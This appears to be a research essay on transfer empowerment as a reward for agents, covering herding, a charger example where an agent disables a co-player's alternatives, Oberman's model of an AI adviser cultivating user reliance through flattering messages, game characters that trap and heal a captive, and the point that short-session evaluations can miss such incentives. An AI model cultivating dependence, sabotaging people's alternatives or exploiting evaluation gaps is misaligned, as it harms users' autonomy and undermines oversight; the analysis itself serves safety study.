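Mun and colleagues also tested whether the influence came from the car's assertiveness or its unpredictability. In simulation, the human driver's progress was about 1,958 units in the trust mode and 1,534 in the influence mode. It was 1,963 with a car that was assertive but easy to read, so they conclude that "predictability, not belief direction, governs influence". However, the result partly reflects their own assumption, because they programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after being sure of the car for a while. Their study with people did not include the assertive but readable car.

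To be effective, a herder must therefore be able to predict its co-player's reactions, and it may also need to be hard to predict itself. If a driver knows that the car will give way at the last moment, the driver will act on that knowledge and the car's nudge will no longer work.

These results do not show that unpredictability raises transfer empowerment. Both groups measured how much the car slowed people down, which is realised influence in one direction. If a driver is so unsure of the car that they yield whatever it does, they make little progress, but the car's transfer empowerment over them is 0 bits. Estimating transfer empowerment would require comparing what drivers do when the car pushes in with what they do when it holds back.

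### Predictability also helps coordination

Designers often want agents to react reliably to each other. Wang and colleagues give the example of two volleyball players unsure who should take a ball that falls between them. If one steps back, the other knows to take it, and both do better. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* and *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) use transfer empowerment as an added incentive for agents to find policies that respond to their partners. On this view, a high $r$ is a sign of good teamwork rather than evidence of herding.

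The objection is right that reliable reactions are not harmful in themselves, but they are not evidence of help either, because an agent can use the same steering method to help a co-player or work against it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot steered people towards situations in which their next move would reveal their goal. In a shared kitchen, this let the robot work out sooner which meal the person was making, and so help them. It also let the robot catch the person sooner in a game of hide-and-seek.

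To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs information that transfer empowerment leaves out, including what the co-player is trying to achieve and how well it would do without the agent. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving studies, participants earned points for making progress and the car earned reward for slowing them down. Successful steering therefore reduced the points they earned for progress, though at intersections it also reduced collisions, which they wanted to avoid. The scripted partners in the earlier simulations had no rewards of their own, so the question of how well they would have done without the agent has no answer.

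It also matters what happens to a co-player that does not comply. If a guide and a guard each point in one of the four directions and the co-player always follows, both have 2 bits of transfer empowerment. But if the co-player tried to go another way, the guide would let it, while the guard would force it back. For any fixed pointing direction, the co-player's own empowerment is therefore 2 bits with the guide and 0 with the guard.

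This comparison fails to detect a bluff. A co-player that runs from a harmless dog could walk in any direction, so its own empowerment is 2 bits, as it is with the guide. To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to know whether the co-player would react the same way if it knew what the agent knows. It would keep following a guide whose directions are good, but it would stop running from the dog.

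## Why would an agent make a co-player dependent on it?

An agent that herds a co-player must rely on reactions the co-player already has. If the agent controls something the co-player needs, it can create a new reaction, because the co-player has a reason to do whatever gets it that thing. An agent rewarded for transfer empowerment gains from such a need, and gains more when the co-player can't get the thing elsewhere.

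### The only charger in town

In another invented example, the co-player is a robot that runs on a battery, and the rewarded agent owns a charger. In each round, the agent either charges the co-player or withholds the charge. A charged co-player is active in the next round. An uncharged co-player finds power elsewhere with probability $q$ and stays active, and otherwise it stands idle. The co-player's sensor registers only whether it is active, so $q$ measures how good its outside option is.

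Information theorists call this a Z-channel. One input (charging) always has the same result, while the other has two possible results. Its capacity is

$$C = \log_2\left(1 + (1-q)\,q^{q/(1-q)}\right).$$

| Chance of finding power elsewhere ($q$) | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 |

At $q = 0.5$, the best mix is to withhold in two rounds out of five. The co-player is then active 80% of the time, so the variety is 0.72 bits. The remainder is 0.4 bits because the agent cannot predict what will happen when it withholds. The score is the difference, 0.32 bits. If the agent removes the outside option, the remainder disappears and the score rises to 1 bit.

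The agent gains much more control from disabling the last alternative charger than from disabling the first. Suppose there are three other chargers, each of which works half the time, independently. The co-player then finds power elsewhere with probability 0.875, and the agent has 0.07 bits of control over it. Disabling one charger adds about 0.08 bits, disabling the second adds 0.18, and disabling the last adds 0.68. An agent that considers only the next act of sabotage may therefore see little reason to do it, while one that plans all three has a strong reason to start.

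The agent could also improve what it offers. Suppose its charger works 90% of the time and the co-player finds power elsewhere 50% of the time, which gives the agent 0.15 bits. Repairing the charger completely raises the score to 0.32, while cutting the co-player's chance of finding power elsewhere by the same ten percentage points raises it only to 0.22. But repair can add only those ten points, whereas the agent can keep cutting the co-player's chance of finding power elsewhere until it reaches zero. That would give the agent 0.76 bits even with the charger unrepaired.

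An agent that charges the co-player in every round still has its full bit, as long as it could have withheld the charge. The co-player may not notice that the other chargers have gone until the agent breaks down or changes its behaviour. The score also doesn't reflect how the dependence came about. An agent has 1 bit whether it found a stranded robot and brought it a charger or stranded the robot itself.

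### Attaching a condition

Suppose the co-player could go to any of eight places. The agent announces one and turns on the charger only if the co-player goes there. If the co-player complies, the agent can get it to any of eight distinguishable positions, which is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The charger still has only two settings, but the agent can choose among eight rules for using it, and the co-player moves itself to the announced place.

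This works only if the co-player wants the charge more than it minds going where the agent sends it, and the agent can see where it went. The co-player must also expect to get no charge if it goes somewhere else. An agent with a second goal that requires an active co-player would have a reason to charge it anyway, and a co-player that knew this could go where it liked.

An agent rewarded only for transfer empowerment loses little by withholding a charge if the co-player recovers. But if one missed charge disables the co-player permanently, withholding it also ends the agent's influence. This makes the threat to withhold a charge less credible and gives the agent a reason to keep the co-player running, much as a game character with a related reward healed its captive.

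The agent also loses more control to outside options when it can attach conditions to charging. Suppose that another charger is available with probability $q$. When it is, the co-player ignores the announcement and goes to one of the eight places at random. Otherwise, the co-player complies. Counting only the co-player's position, the agent has 3 bits of control at $q = 0$, 2.33 at $q = 0.1$ and 0.78 at $q = 0.5$. Closing off an outside option that works half the time therefore gains the agent 2.2 bits, more than three times what it gained when the agent could only charge or withhold.

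The agent doesn't need the announcement if its horizon is long enough. Suppose the co-player tries the places in order and stays at the first one where it receives a charge. On the first visit, the co-player is in place 1 whatever the rule, so the agent has 0 bits. On the second, the co-player is in place 1 or place 2, depending on the rule, so the agent has 1 bit. The agent has 2 bits on the fourth visit and 3 on the eighth, provided the co-player's battery lasts that long.

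### Power and dependence between people

Social psychologists drew the distinction between plain and conditional supply in the 1950s. Thibaut and Kelley introduced the terms "fate control" and "behaviour control" in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), and Callahan (1973) explains them in *Conditions Affecting Attempts to Convert Fate Control to Behavior Control*. Fate control is the ability to affect another person's outcomes whatever that person does. Behaviour control is the ability to make it worthwhile for another person to change their actions by changing one's own. Parents have fate control over an infant. As the child grows, they convert it into behaviour control by rewarding some actions and not others.

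Callahan illustrates the conversion with a small table of rewards. In pure fate control, one person can give the other either 5 points or nothing, whichever of two options the other has chosen. If the first person gives the points only after one of the options, the second has to choose that option to earn anything. This works only while the first person keeps watching and responding. The agent with the charger makes the same conversion when, instead of simply charging or withholding, it charges only in the place it has named.

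People can arrive at such rules without talking. Callahan describes experiments by Kelley, Thibaut, Radloff and Mundy (1962) in which each member of a pair controlled the other's rewards but neither knew it. Over repeated rounds, the pairs tended to learn responses that rewarded both.

But people with fate control often don't convert it into control over behaviour. Callahan cites two earlier studies that did not find the expected attempts to do so, and suggests that participants saw this use of their power as illegitimate. In Callahan's own experiment, 80 students each supervised a worker who addressed envelopes, and decided after each work period how much to pay. The worker was actually a member of the research team. Men with wide control over pay used it to push for better performance when their own earnings depended on the worker. Women tended to pay according to performance, though that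 result was marginal. The differences were modest, and Callahan thinks other norms discouraged the supervisors from behaving in ways that might look exploitative. An agent rewarded for transfer empowerment has no such norms unless its designer adds them.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned dependence into a general theory of power. One party's dependence on another increases with how much it wants the things the other can help it get, and decreases with how available those things are elsewhere. With $P_{AB}$ for the power of $A$ over $B$ and $D_{BA}$ for the dependence of $B$ on $A$, Emerson's central claim is

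$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}.$$

Emerson also defines power as a potential, so it exists even in encounters where the stronger party demands nothing. Transfer empowerment applies the same idea to the agent that always charges.

However, Emerson's power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other, while transfer empowerment is the logarithm of how many outcomes the agent can select reliably. A blackmailer who can make someone do one terrible thing has great power in Emerson's sense but only 1 bit of transfer empowerment. Someone who can send a friend to any of eight equally pleasant cafés has 3 bits, despite overcoming almost no resistance. A reward for transfer empowerment favours dependence because a dependent co-player complies more reliably, but it does not favour harsh demands as such.

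According to Emerson, unequal relations tend to lead to changes that restore the balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, or find it elsewhere. It can also make the stronger party more invested in the relationship, for example by giving it status, or join with others so that the stronger party loses its alternatives. Emerson's example is a loan agent who is the only source of capital for a community of home builders, all of whom would welcome a new lender.

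An agent rewarded for transfer empowerment has a reason to obstruct the first two changes, since both make the co-player's compliance less reliable. It would want the home builders to keep needing loans and new lenders to stay away. It has less reason to mind becoming dependent itself, because its reward does not include the co-player's influence over it. Emerson points out that equal power does not cancel out, so two people who depend heavily on each other can each exert profound control. Two such agents could both have high transfer empowerment without either depriving the other of anything.

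The agent's own alternatives still matter indirectly. The partner with better alternatives usually has more power, according to Thibaut and Kelley's theory as summarised in *Power and Social Influence in Relationships* (Simpson, Farrell and colleagues, 2015). An agent that can do without the co-player loses little by withholding, so its conditions are more credible.

The weaker party may also change its values so that the demands hurt less. Emerson calls this cost reduction and notes that it does not necessarily change the balance of power. It could benefit the rewarded agent, because a co-player that no longer minds complying will probably comply more consistently.

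### Outside options in the laboratory

Sociologists have tested ideas like Emerson's with bargaining games, which Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) review in *Social Exchange Networks*. In the standard design, each participant has a fixed position in a network and bargains with neighbours over how to divide a fixed sum. If two participants fail to agree, both get nothing from that exchange.

In one prominent theory, the most a participant can extract depends on the partner's best alternative. If two people are dividing 24 points and one of them could get 10 from somebody else, the other can hope for at most 14. If that alternative disappears, the ceiling rises to 24. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

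Cook and Emerson tested the effect of the value of alternatives in 1978, giving every participant the same number of possible partners. When the relationships were equally valuable, the gap in earnings between the central participant and the others became very small. When exchanges with the central participant were worth more than exchanges among the others, the gap persisted. The quality of the alternatives therefore mattered even when their number was the same. Likewise, in the charger example, three chargers that hardly ever work protect the co-player less than one that nearly always does.

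In a 1984 experiment by Cook and Gillmore, two weaker participants could join forces against a stronger one. They did so more often when the imbalance was greater, and the coalition and the stronger participant then split the profits almost equally. An agent with several dependent co-players may therefore have a reason to keep them from joining forces, although the participants were not trying to maximise influence.

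The exact relationship between dependence and power is less certain. Neuhofer and colleagues report a 2008 comparison of ten theories in which the one most directly descended from Emerson's ranked ninth. These experiments also measured earnings, which reflect the influence a participant actually had rather than how many different outcomes they could have brought about.

### An adviser that people come to rely on

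Advice can also create dependence. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses an AI adviser that can only send messages to a person, who is always free to ignore them. In the model, the advice itself can change how much the person relies on it. Some researchers have regarded such advisers as safe because they cannot act on the world directly.

Reliance, written $e$ here, is the probability that the person does what the message recommends in a given round. Otherwise, the person does what they would have done anyway. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and after a year follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The driver's goals have not changed, but the driver has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

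From one round to the next, reliance changes according to

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,e_t + \eta\,(1-e_t).$$

The growth rate $\eta$ depends on the message and is high for flattering or engaging ones. The factor $1-e_t$ is the room left for reliance to grow, so growth slows as the person relies more on the adviser. The decay rate $\delta$ is the fraction of reliance that fades each round. Oberman calls the rule a deliberate caricature that keeps only decay and growth up to a ceiling.

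The main lemma requires what Oberman calls the echo assumption, that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done unaided, including carrying on as before. Under this assumption, more reliance never reduces the adviser's power, because the adviser can still reproduce everything it could do when the person relied on it less. Suppose reliance rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The adviser can give its old advice half the time and otherwise recommend what the person was going to do anyway. The person then acts on the old advice 40% of the time, as before.

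Without the echo assumption, the lemma can fail. Oberman describes an adviser that wants the person to choose option A but can only recommend option B. More reliance works against this adviser because it pulls the person towards B. Oberman considers the echo assumption realistic for an adviser that can write any text up to some length.

For the person, the lemma shows that the value they could still secure if the adviser turned against them never rises as their reliance grows. Suppose a person would always choose a worthwhile task if left alone, and the adviser always recommends that task. The person loses nothing as long as the adviser keeps recommending it. But with a reliance of 0.8, if the adviser switched to recommending something worthless, the person would do the worthwhile task only 20% of the time.

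### When cultivating reliance pays

Oberman's adviser earns its reward from the person's approval in each round and gets no direct reward for influence. It chooses between a plain, helpful answer and a slightly less useful message that encourages reliance. The second option lowers immediate approval by $c$. Each unit of reliance raises approval by $\alpha$ in every later round, because someone who defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher.

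Whether the investment pays depends on patience. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the adviser multiplies rewards for each round of delay. In an open-ended relationship, cultivation pays only if $\gamma$ exceeds

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and no decay, the threshold for the discount factor $\gamma$ is about 0.909. An adviser with a lower discount factor gives plain answers in every round. An adviser with $\gamma = 0.95$ that starts from zero reliance cultivates it for 64 rounds, until it reaches about 0.47. Further cultivation is then no longer worthwhile, because reliance has too little room left to grow.

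Now suppose reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. The first cultivating message raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every remaining round. In a session of 15 rounds, these additions are worth 0.097 after discounting, slightly less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending the message. In a session of 16 rounds, they are worth 0.102. The extra round therefore changes the best policy from never cultivating to cultivating once, although the adviser and its reward are the same.

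The outcome barely changes, since a single cultivating message leaves reliance at only 1%. The example matters for safety tests because an evaluation in short sessions could miss an incentive that appears in longer ones. The result assumes that reliance itself raises approval. If it doesn't ($\alpha = 0$), the adviser has no reason to cultivate reliance at any horizon. Oberman also analyses caps on influence and memory resets as safeguards.

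### Rewarding the adviser for influence

If the adviser's reward were transfer empowerment, that assumption would not be necessary, because reliance would raise the reward directly. Suppose the adviser has $M$ messages, each of which directs the co-player to a different state, and the co-player never reaches any of these states by its own choice. With probability $e$ the co-player's state then reveals exactly which message the adviser sent. Otherwise it reveals nothing. The capacity is

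$$C = e\log_2 M.$$

This link between Oberman's model and transfer empowerment follows from the definitions. Oberman does not use capacity to measure the person's losses, because capacity does not reflect whether the person can still get what they value.

Withholding the charger stops the co-player in a fraction $1-q$ of rounds, just as a message redirects it in a fraction $e$. An adviser that can either send one directing message or recommend no change has the same capacity as the agent with the charger, with $e$ in place of $1-q$. Building trust and removing alternatives therefore have the same effect on the reward.

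The echo assumption is also unnecessary here, at least when influence is measured one step ahead and the co-player's unaided behaviour stays the same. Lowering reliance from 0.8 to 0.4 is equivalent to taking the co-player's resulting state and, half the time, replacing it with the state it would have reached unaided. This replacement cannot add information about the message, so capacity cannot be higher at 0.4 than at 0.8. In Oberman's example, the adviser can only recommend B, so capacity is zero at every level of reliance. The adviser gets worse at obtaining A as reliance grows, but its transfer empowerment does not fall.

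If every message cultivates reliance at the same rate, reliance approaches $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$. With growth $\eta = 0.1$ and decay $\delta = 0.02$, this limit is 0.83. Starting from zero and with eight messages, transfer empowerment rises as follows.

| Rounds of advice | Reliance | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
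| Long run | 0.83 | 2.50 |

An agent with no other reward loses nothing by cultivating reliance, so $c$ is zero and so is Oberman's threshold. Any concern for the future is then enough to make cultivation worthwhile, and the agent has no reason to stop at an intermediate level. If the agent also has a task reward, $c$ is positive whenever the messages that build reliance are less useful for the task.

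An adviser can earn this reward benignly, by giving reliably good advice and so gaining people's trust. But the reward stays the same if the advice stops being useful, as long as people still follow it. The reward also gives the adviser no reason to explain its reasoning or teach a skill if that would let the co-player manage alone.

Oberman's model does not account for a person using a message to form a different plan. For example, a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. If the agent can predict this response, it counts as transfer empowerment, so $e\log_2 M$ can be too low. The model also holds the person's unaided ability fixed, although Oberman notes that skills deteriorate with disuse. In the charger example, the co-player might gradually forget how to find power elsewhere. Its outside option would then shrink without any sabotage,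 and the agent's score would rise.

### Does use deepen reliance?

The growth rule assumes that people come to rely more on an adviser as they use it. Studies of chatbot users offer some support for this, but they measure something different from $e$.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) report a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. They varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Across all conditions, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be more emotionally dependent on it, feel lonelier and socialise less.

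The link between daily use and dependence fits the growth rule, but it does not establish that use causes dependence. The experiment randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of daily use, and people who are already dependent may use a chatbot more. Dependence also varied with the type of conversation, which a single growth rate would not capture. Personal topics tended to produce lower emotional dependence than open-ended conversations, while non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it, though trust could lead to dependence or the reverse.

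*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) tracked two groups of users over time. In one group, a measure of dependence related to withdrawal rose by about 18%. In the other, the sense of failing to cut down on time spent with AI rose by a similar amount, but the first group showed no such increase. This is mixed evidence at best that use steadily deepens reliance, because one would expect such an effect to raise the same measures in both groups.

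Emotional dependence also differs from following advice. Someone may miss a chatbot badly when it is unavailable and still ignore its recommendations, and a driver may follow every instruction from a navigation system without feeling attached to it. To estimate $\eta$, researchers would have to vary how much advice people receive and record how often they follow it when they would otherwise have done something else.

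Influence can also fade with use, as the car's did in Sagheb and colleagues' driving experiments. But that car was holding drivers back, so they had a reason to learn to resist it. A person whose adviser is usually right has less reason to resist and may not notice when the advice begins to serve another purpose.

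## What happened when game characters were given such rewards?

The adviser and the robot with the charger are theoretical models. The closest experiments with working agents come from video games, where Guckelsberger and colleagues built a companion to help the player (2016) and an enemy based on the same principle (2018). Each character maximised a weighted sum of three quantities, only one of which was transfer empowerment over the player. Any conclusion about transfer empowerment therefore depends on working out which of the three produced each behaviour.

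Both games take place on a grid. The figures take turns, and the player tries to reach a goal. The character is the rewarded agent, and the player is the co-player.

### How the characters choose their actions

In each turn, the character picks the action with the highest expected value of

$$\alpha_A\,\mathfrak{E}_A + \alpha_B\,\mathfrak{E}_B + \alpha_T\,\mathfrak{E}_{A\to B}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}_A$ is the character's own empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}_B$ is the player's, and $\mathfrak{E}_{A\to B}$ is the transfer empowerment from the character to the player. The researchers set the three weights. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had proposed this rule for groups of creative programs earlier in 2016, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*.

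| Default setting | Companion (2016) | Enemy (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own empowerment | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight on the player's empowerment | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight on transfer empowerment | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Horizon | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Range of the sensors | 2 cells | 3 cells |

Both characters choose their actions by calculation, without learning. For each available action, the character works out which states could follow. It calculates the player's empowerment at the player's next turn, and the other two quantities after the player has moved. The calculation covers every possible sequence of moves. An enemy that can step in four directions or stand still has 125 three-step sequences, the player has up to 125 ways of moving in between, and the enemy repeats the count for every state its next action could lead to. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the horizon, so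 the horizons are short. The character also commits to only one action at a time, so anything that looks like a long plan is a series of separate choices.

Each figure perceives its own position, direction and health, and the identity and relative position of nearby figures. The player also perceives whether it has won or lost. Neither the character nor the player perceives the other's health, so a character that maximised only its own empowerment would have no direct reason to respond to the player's injuries.

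Both characters treat all the player's possible actions as equally likely, so the enemy assumes the player is as likely to walk into lava as to stay on solid ground. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge that this is crude and suggest modelling the player as an agent that maximises its own empowerment.

They also made a figure's ability to act depend on its health. In many games, a wounded figure can do everything a healthy one can until it dies, so a character that looks two steps ahead registers no loss from a wound unless death is at most two steps away. With the change, each action of a figure with health $h$ out of a maximum $h_{\max}$ succeeds with probability $h/h_{\max}$ and otherwise does nothing. At half health, a figure's one-step empowerment on open floor falls from 2.32 bits to exactly 1, so the character registers the damage at once.

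### The companion

The companion's game consists of rooms joined by corridors. Its enemies always chase or shoot at the nearest figure that is not an enemy. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the companion's weights by trial and kept them the same in all scenarios.

In one scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. The companion kills the enemy whenever the weight on the player's empowerment is above zero, whatever the other two weights are, and even if the enemy poses no threat to the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect the companion to be indifferent when that weight is zero, because it would have no access to the player's sensor. But this holds only if the transfer weight is also zero, since the transfer channel ends at the same sensor. A companion rewarded only for transfer empowerment would also have a reason to keep the player alive, because it can't influence what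 a dead player perceives.

Another scenario tests whether the companion follows the player out of a room and through a corridor one cell wide. In a rough calculation that counts only positions, the companion can reach 13 cells in two steps on open floor (3.70 bits) but only 5 in the corridor (2.32 bits). With a weight of 0.2 on its own empowerment, this difference lowers its score by 0.28 points. To make up for that, it needs 0.92 bits of additional influence over the player if the transfer weight is 0.3, or 2.76 bits if it is 0.1. In the experiment, the companion followed the player when the transfer weight was at least 0.3 and the other weights were at their defaults. If it had maximised only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of the room.

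The companion also keeps out of the player's way. The player, too, can reach 13 cells in two steps. A companion that stands still directly in front of the player blocks two of those cells, the one it occupies and the one behind it, but a companion that stands still diagonally from the player blocks only one. The player's empowerment is therefore higher when the companion stands diagonally, while transfer empowerment keeps the companion close. The companion settles diagonally next to the player and either leads or follows.

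To stop the companion from fleeing the player's line of fire, Guckelsberger and colleagues made it ignore any player action that had more than a set probability of reducing the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero. It still took the player's less dangerous actions into account.

In the last scenario, one enemy threatens the companion and another threatens the player. If the player can survive a hit, the companion saves itself first, then kills the player's attacker and finally its own attacker. If the next hit would kill the player, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player.

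### The enemy

The enemy in the 2018 study could at first only move or stand still. Guckelsberger and colleagues controlled the player themselves and added hazards and abilities step by step.

In one level, a wall with a narrow gap at each side divided the arena. An enemy with a long-range weapon stayed in its own half, where it had more room to move, and killed the player with two shots if the player entered. Guckelsberger and colleagues then changed the weight on the player's empowerment to −1 and lowered the weight on the enemy's own empowerment to 0.1 or 0 (their text and a caption give different values). With these weights, the enemy chased the player and shot at it. When the player had the same weapon, the enemy dodged and kept its distance.

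The next level is a platform surrounded by lava, which takes one of a figure's four health points per turn. With no special abilities, the enemy walks up to the player and blocks it. The cell count that kept the companion on the diagonal also explains this, because an enemy with a negative weight on the player's empowerment does better where it takes away two cells than where it takes away one. Once it can push, the enemy shoves the player into the lava and blocks every route back.

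Guckelsberger and colleagues then let the enemy restore one of the player's health points per turn, an ability that games usually give only to allies. The enemy still pushed the player into the lava. But when the player was about to die, the enemy healed it, keeping it alive with too little health to get back to the platform. When the researchers reduced the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, the enemy let the player die.

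Other abilities changed how the enemy protected itself. When it could fly, it crossed the lava to escape the player's close-range attacks and came back to shoot once the player had turned away. When a tile in the middle of the platform restored health, a badly wounded enemy occupied it and pushed the player off if necessary.

In the last level, the enemy can hurt the player from a distance. The player has to get past three turrets, and the enemy starts in a separate area next to three triggers. Each turret fires while a character stands on its trigger. The enemy steps on the right triggers to hit the player, and when the player is between two turrets, it waits between their triggers. As the player nears the passage to the enemy's area, the enemy leaves the triggers and attacks directly. If it has only one of its two health points left, it stays where it is and shoots.

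### Which quantity produced which behaviour?

Guckelsberger and colleagues sometimes changed a weight and observed a different behaviour. In other cases, they inferred the cause of the behaviour from maps of each quantity's value at different positions, which is weaker evidence.

| Behaviour | Quantity mainly responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companion kills the player's attacker | Player's empowerment, positive weight | Occurs at every positive weight |
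| Companion follows through the corridor | Transfer empowerment | Occurs at a weight of at least 0.3 |
| Companion stays close without blocking | Transfer and player's empowerment | Maps |
| Enemy blocks the player, pushes it into lava and bars its return | Player's empowerment, negative weight | Inferred from the rule |
| Enemy heals its captive | Own empowerment | Player dies when the weight is lower |
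| Enemy uses the right trigger | Transfer and player's empowerment | Maps |
| Enemy dodges and restores its health | Own empowerment | Maps |

Work on other agents supports the last row. Ji and colleagues' Crafter agent, which maximises only its own empowerment, also learned to dodge and kill enemies, because dying would leave it with no control.

Both studies give transfer empowerment a positive weight, which mainly keeps the character where it can affect the player, though not necessarily nearby. In the turret level, the enemy's own empowerment does not help it find the right trigger, because its sensor does not register the player's health. Transfer empowerment does help, because it is highest on and around the trigger of the turret that can currently hit the player. A character with no other reward would not have to pull that trigger, because the reward is for potential influence. The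 negative weight on the player's empowerment gives the enemy a reason to fire, since a hit reduces what the player can do.

The sign of that weight best explains why one character helps and the other harms. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect without any reward for transfer empowerment. When one of their linked pendulums maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could swing upright over a much larger range of strengths, including some at which it could not do so alone. The tendon already kept the two within reach of each other, so a reward for staying close was unnecessary.

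The healing enemy is harder to interpret, because the enemy's own empowerment and its transfer empowerment over the player both favour keeping the player alive, while the player's empowerment counts against it. If the player dies, its empowerment and the enemy's transfer empowerment both fall to zero. With the weight on the enemy's own empowerment at zero and the other weights at their defaults, keeping the player alive gives a higher reward than letting it die only if the transfer empowerment is more than five times the player's empowerment. If the player had half a bit of empowerment, the enemy would need more than 2.5 bits of transfer empowerment. The enemy's own empowerment can also make keeping the player alive worthwhile, because the enemy's sensor registers where the player is. A living player that it can push around therefore adds to the outcomes it can bring about, as the pushable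 box did for Klyubin and colleagues' agent.

An enemy rewarded only for transfer empowerment would heal a dying player whenever it could, because nothing else in its reward would count against healing. It is less clear whether the enemy would put the player in the lava in the first place. There, the player would depend on the enemy to survive, and the charger example shows why such dependence gives the enemy more influence. But the enemy can already push the player from cell to cell on the platform, and it might lose some of that control in the lava.

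The health rule may also give such an enemy a reason to wound the player. The enemy treats the player's moves as random, so they add noise wherever both characters affect the player's position. One random move has an entropy of 2.32 bits for a healthy player that can step four ways or stand still, but 1.77 bits for a player at half health, whose steps often fail. By this calculation, a wound works like partial confinement and can raise transfer empowerment as long as the player survives. Neither study examined this effect, which depends on a rule that the researchers introduced to make up for a short horizon.

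The companion and enemy studies differ in their horizons, levels, abilities and other weights as well as in the sign, so comparing them does not isolate the sign's effect. Both studies are qualitative, and neither reports how often each behaviour occurred. The 2018 study also deliberately focused on the combinations of abilities and hazards that changed behaviour the most. The scenarios show that the rule can produce a captor or a bodyguard, but not how often it would do so in an arbitrary game.

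### Later tests

*A quantitative study of interactions*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, tested the same rule on a larger scale. It compared three versions of the character over 39,240 games on 120 maps, with varying game rules. The player was a program that plans by simulating many possible continuations. It scored fewer points alongside a character with weights meant to produce antagonism than alongside one that acted at random. The weights meant to produce support did not lead to supportive behaviour. At least in games of this kind, there is therefore stronger evidence that the rule can produce harm than that it can produce help.

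No published experiment appears to have rewarded an agent only for transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from its actions to a co-player's sensors. In September 2026, a research agenda by Belikov still listed influence over other agents among the objectives that researchers could give an agent. The closest experiments either combine transfer empowerment with another reward or measure influence differently.

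*Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* combined transfer empowerment with a task reward that two agents shared. A speaker knew which landmark was the target, and a listener had to reach it by following the speaker's messages. The channel ended at the listener's next action, not at its sensor. In the hardest version, the listener could not see the landmarks and had to avoid six obstacles. Adding transfer empowerment there reduced the average distance to the target from 0.52 to 0.44 and cut collisions by more than half. In the simplest version, it increased the distance from 0.22 to 0.41.

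After this training, the speaker had almost perfect control over the listener's movements, partly because the method also trained the listener to respond more reliably. In the dungeon games, the character had to work with the player's existing behaviour. An agent that trains alongside its co-player can gain influence because the training makes the co-player easier to steer. This helped both agents here because they shared a goal, so the experiment does not show what the speaker would have done with its control if their goals had differed.

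*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) comes closer to a reward for influence alone, although it used mutual information rather than capacity. Two agents moved along a line and earned intrinsic rewards for influencing each other and for being open to influence. They still interacted when the researchers removed the reward for being open to influence. In another test, one agent also earned a task reward for getting the other into a particular half of the line, and only the first agent knew which half. It learned to guide the second agent by using interaction as a reward. The second agent did not cooperate when it had no intrinsic reward, and it was harder to guide when both agents were rewarded only for influence. Interaction was valuable to the second agent, so the first could use it much as the owner of the charger uses electricity.

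## Would such an agent open a locked door?

One experiment seems to contradict much of the argument so far. An agent rewarded for influencing its co-player let the co-player out of a box, while an agent without that reward left it inside. Natasha Jaques and colleagues describe the experiment, "Box Trapped", in a supplement to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (posted in 2018, published in 2019).

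The co-player starts inside the box. The other agent stands outside among apples, which earn it task reward and never run out, and can open the box with a special action. An agent trained only to collect apples opened the box in 0% of runs once its behaviour had settled. An agent that also received the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps, which let both eat.

This is good evidence that a reward for influence can produce help, but the reward was for realised influence. Transfer empowerment rewards potential influence, which favours the opposite action at the same door.

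### A reward for the effect of an action

The influence reward relies on a counterfactual comparison. After the agent has taken action $a$, the calculation starts from the probabilities $p(b \mid a)$ of each action $b$ that the co-player might take in response. It then replaces $a$ with other actions the agent could have taken, $\tilde a$, and works out the co-player's response to each. Averaging these responses, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each action, gives $p(b)$, the co-player's behaviour if it ignored what the agent did. The reward is the gap between the two distributions:

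$$c(a) = \sum_b p(b \mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b)}, \qquad p(b) = \sum_{\tilde a} p(\tilde a)\,p(b \mid \tilde a).$$

This gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the co-player would have behaved the same way anyway, and large if the agent's action made the co-player do something it would otherwise rarely do. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of this divergence and the apples it collects.

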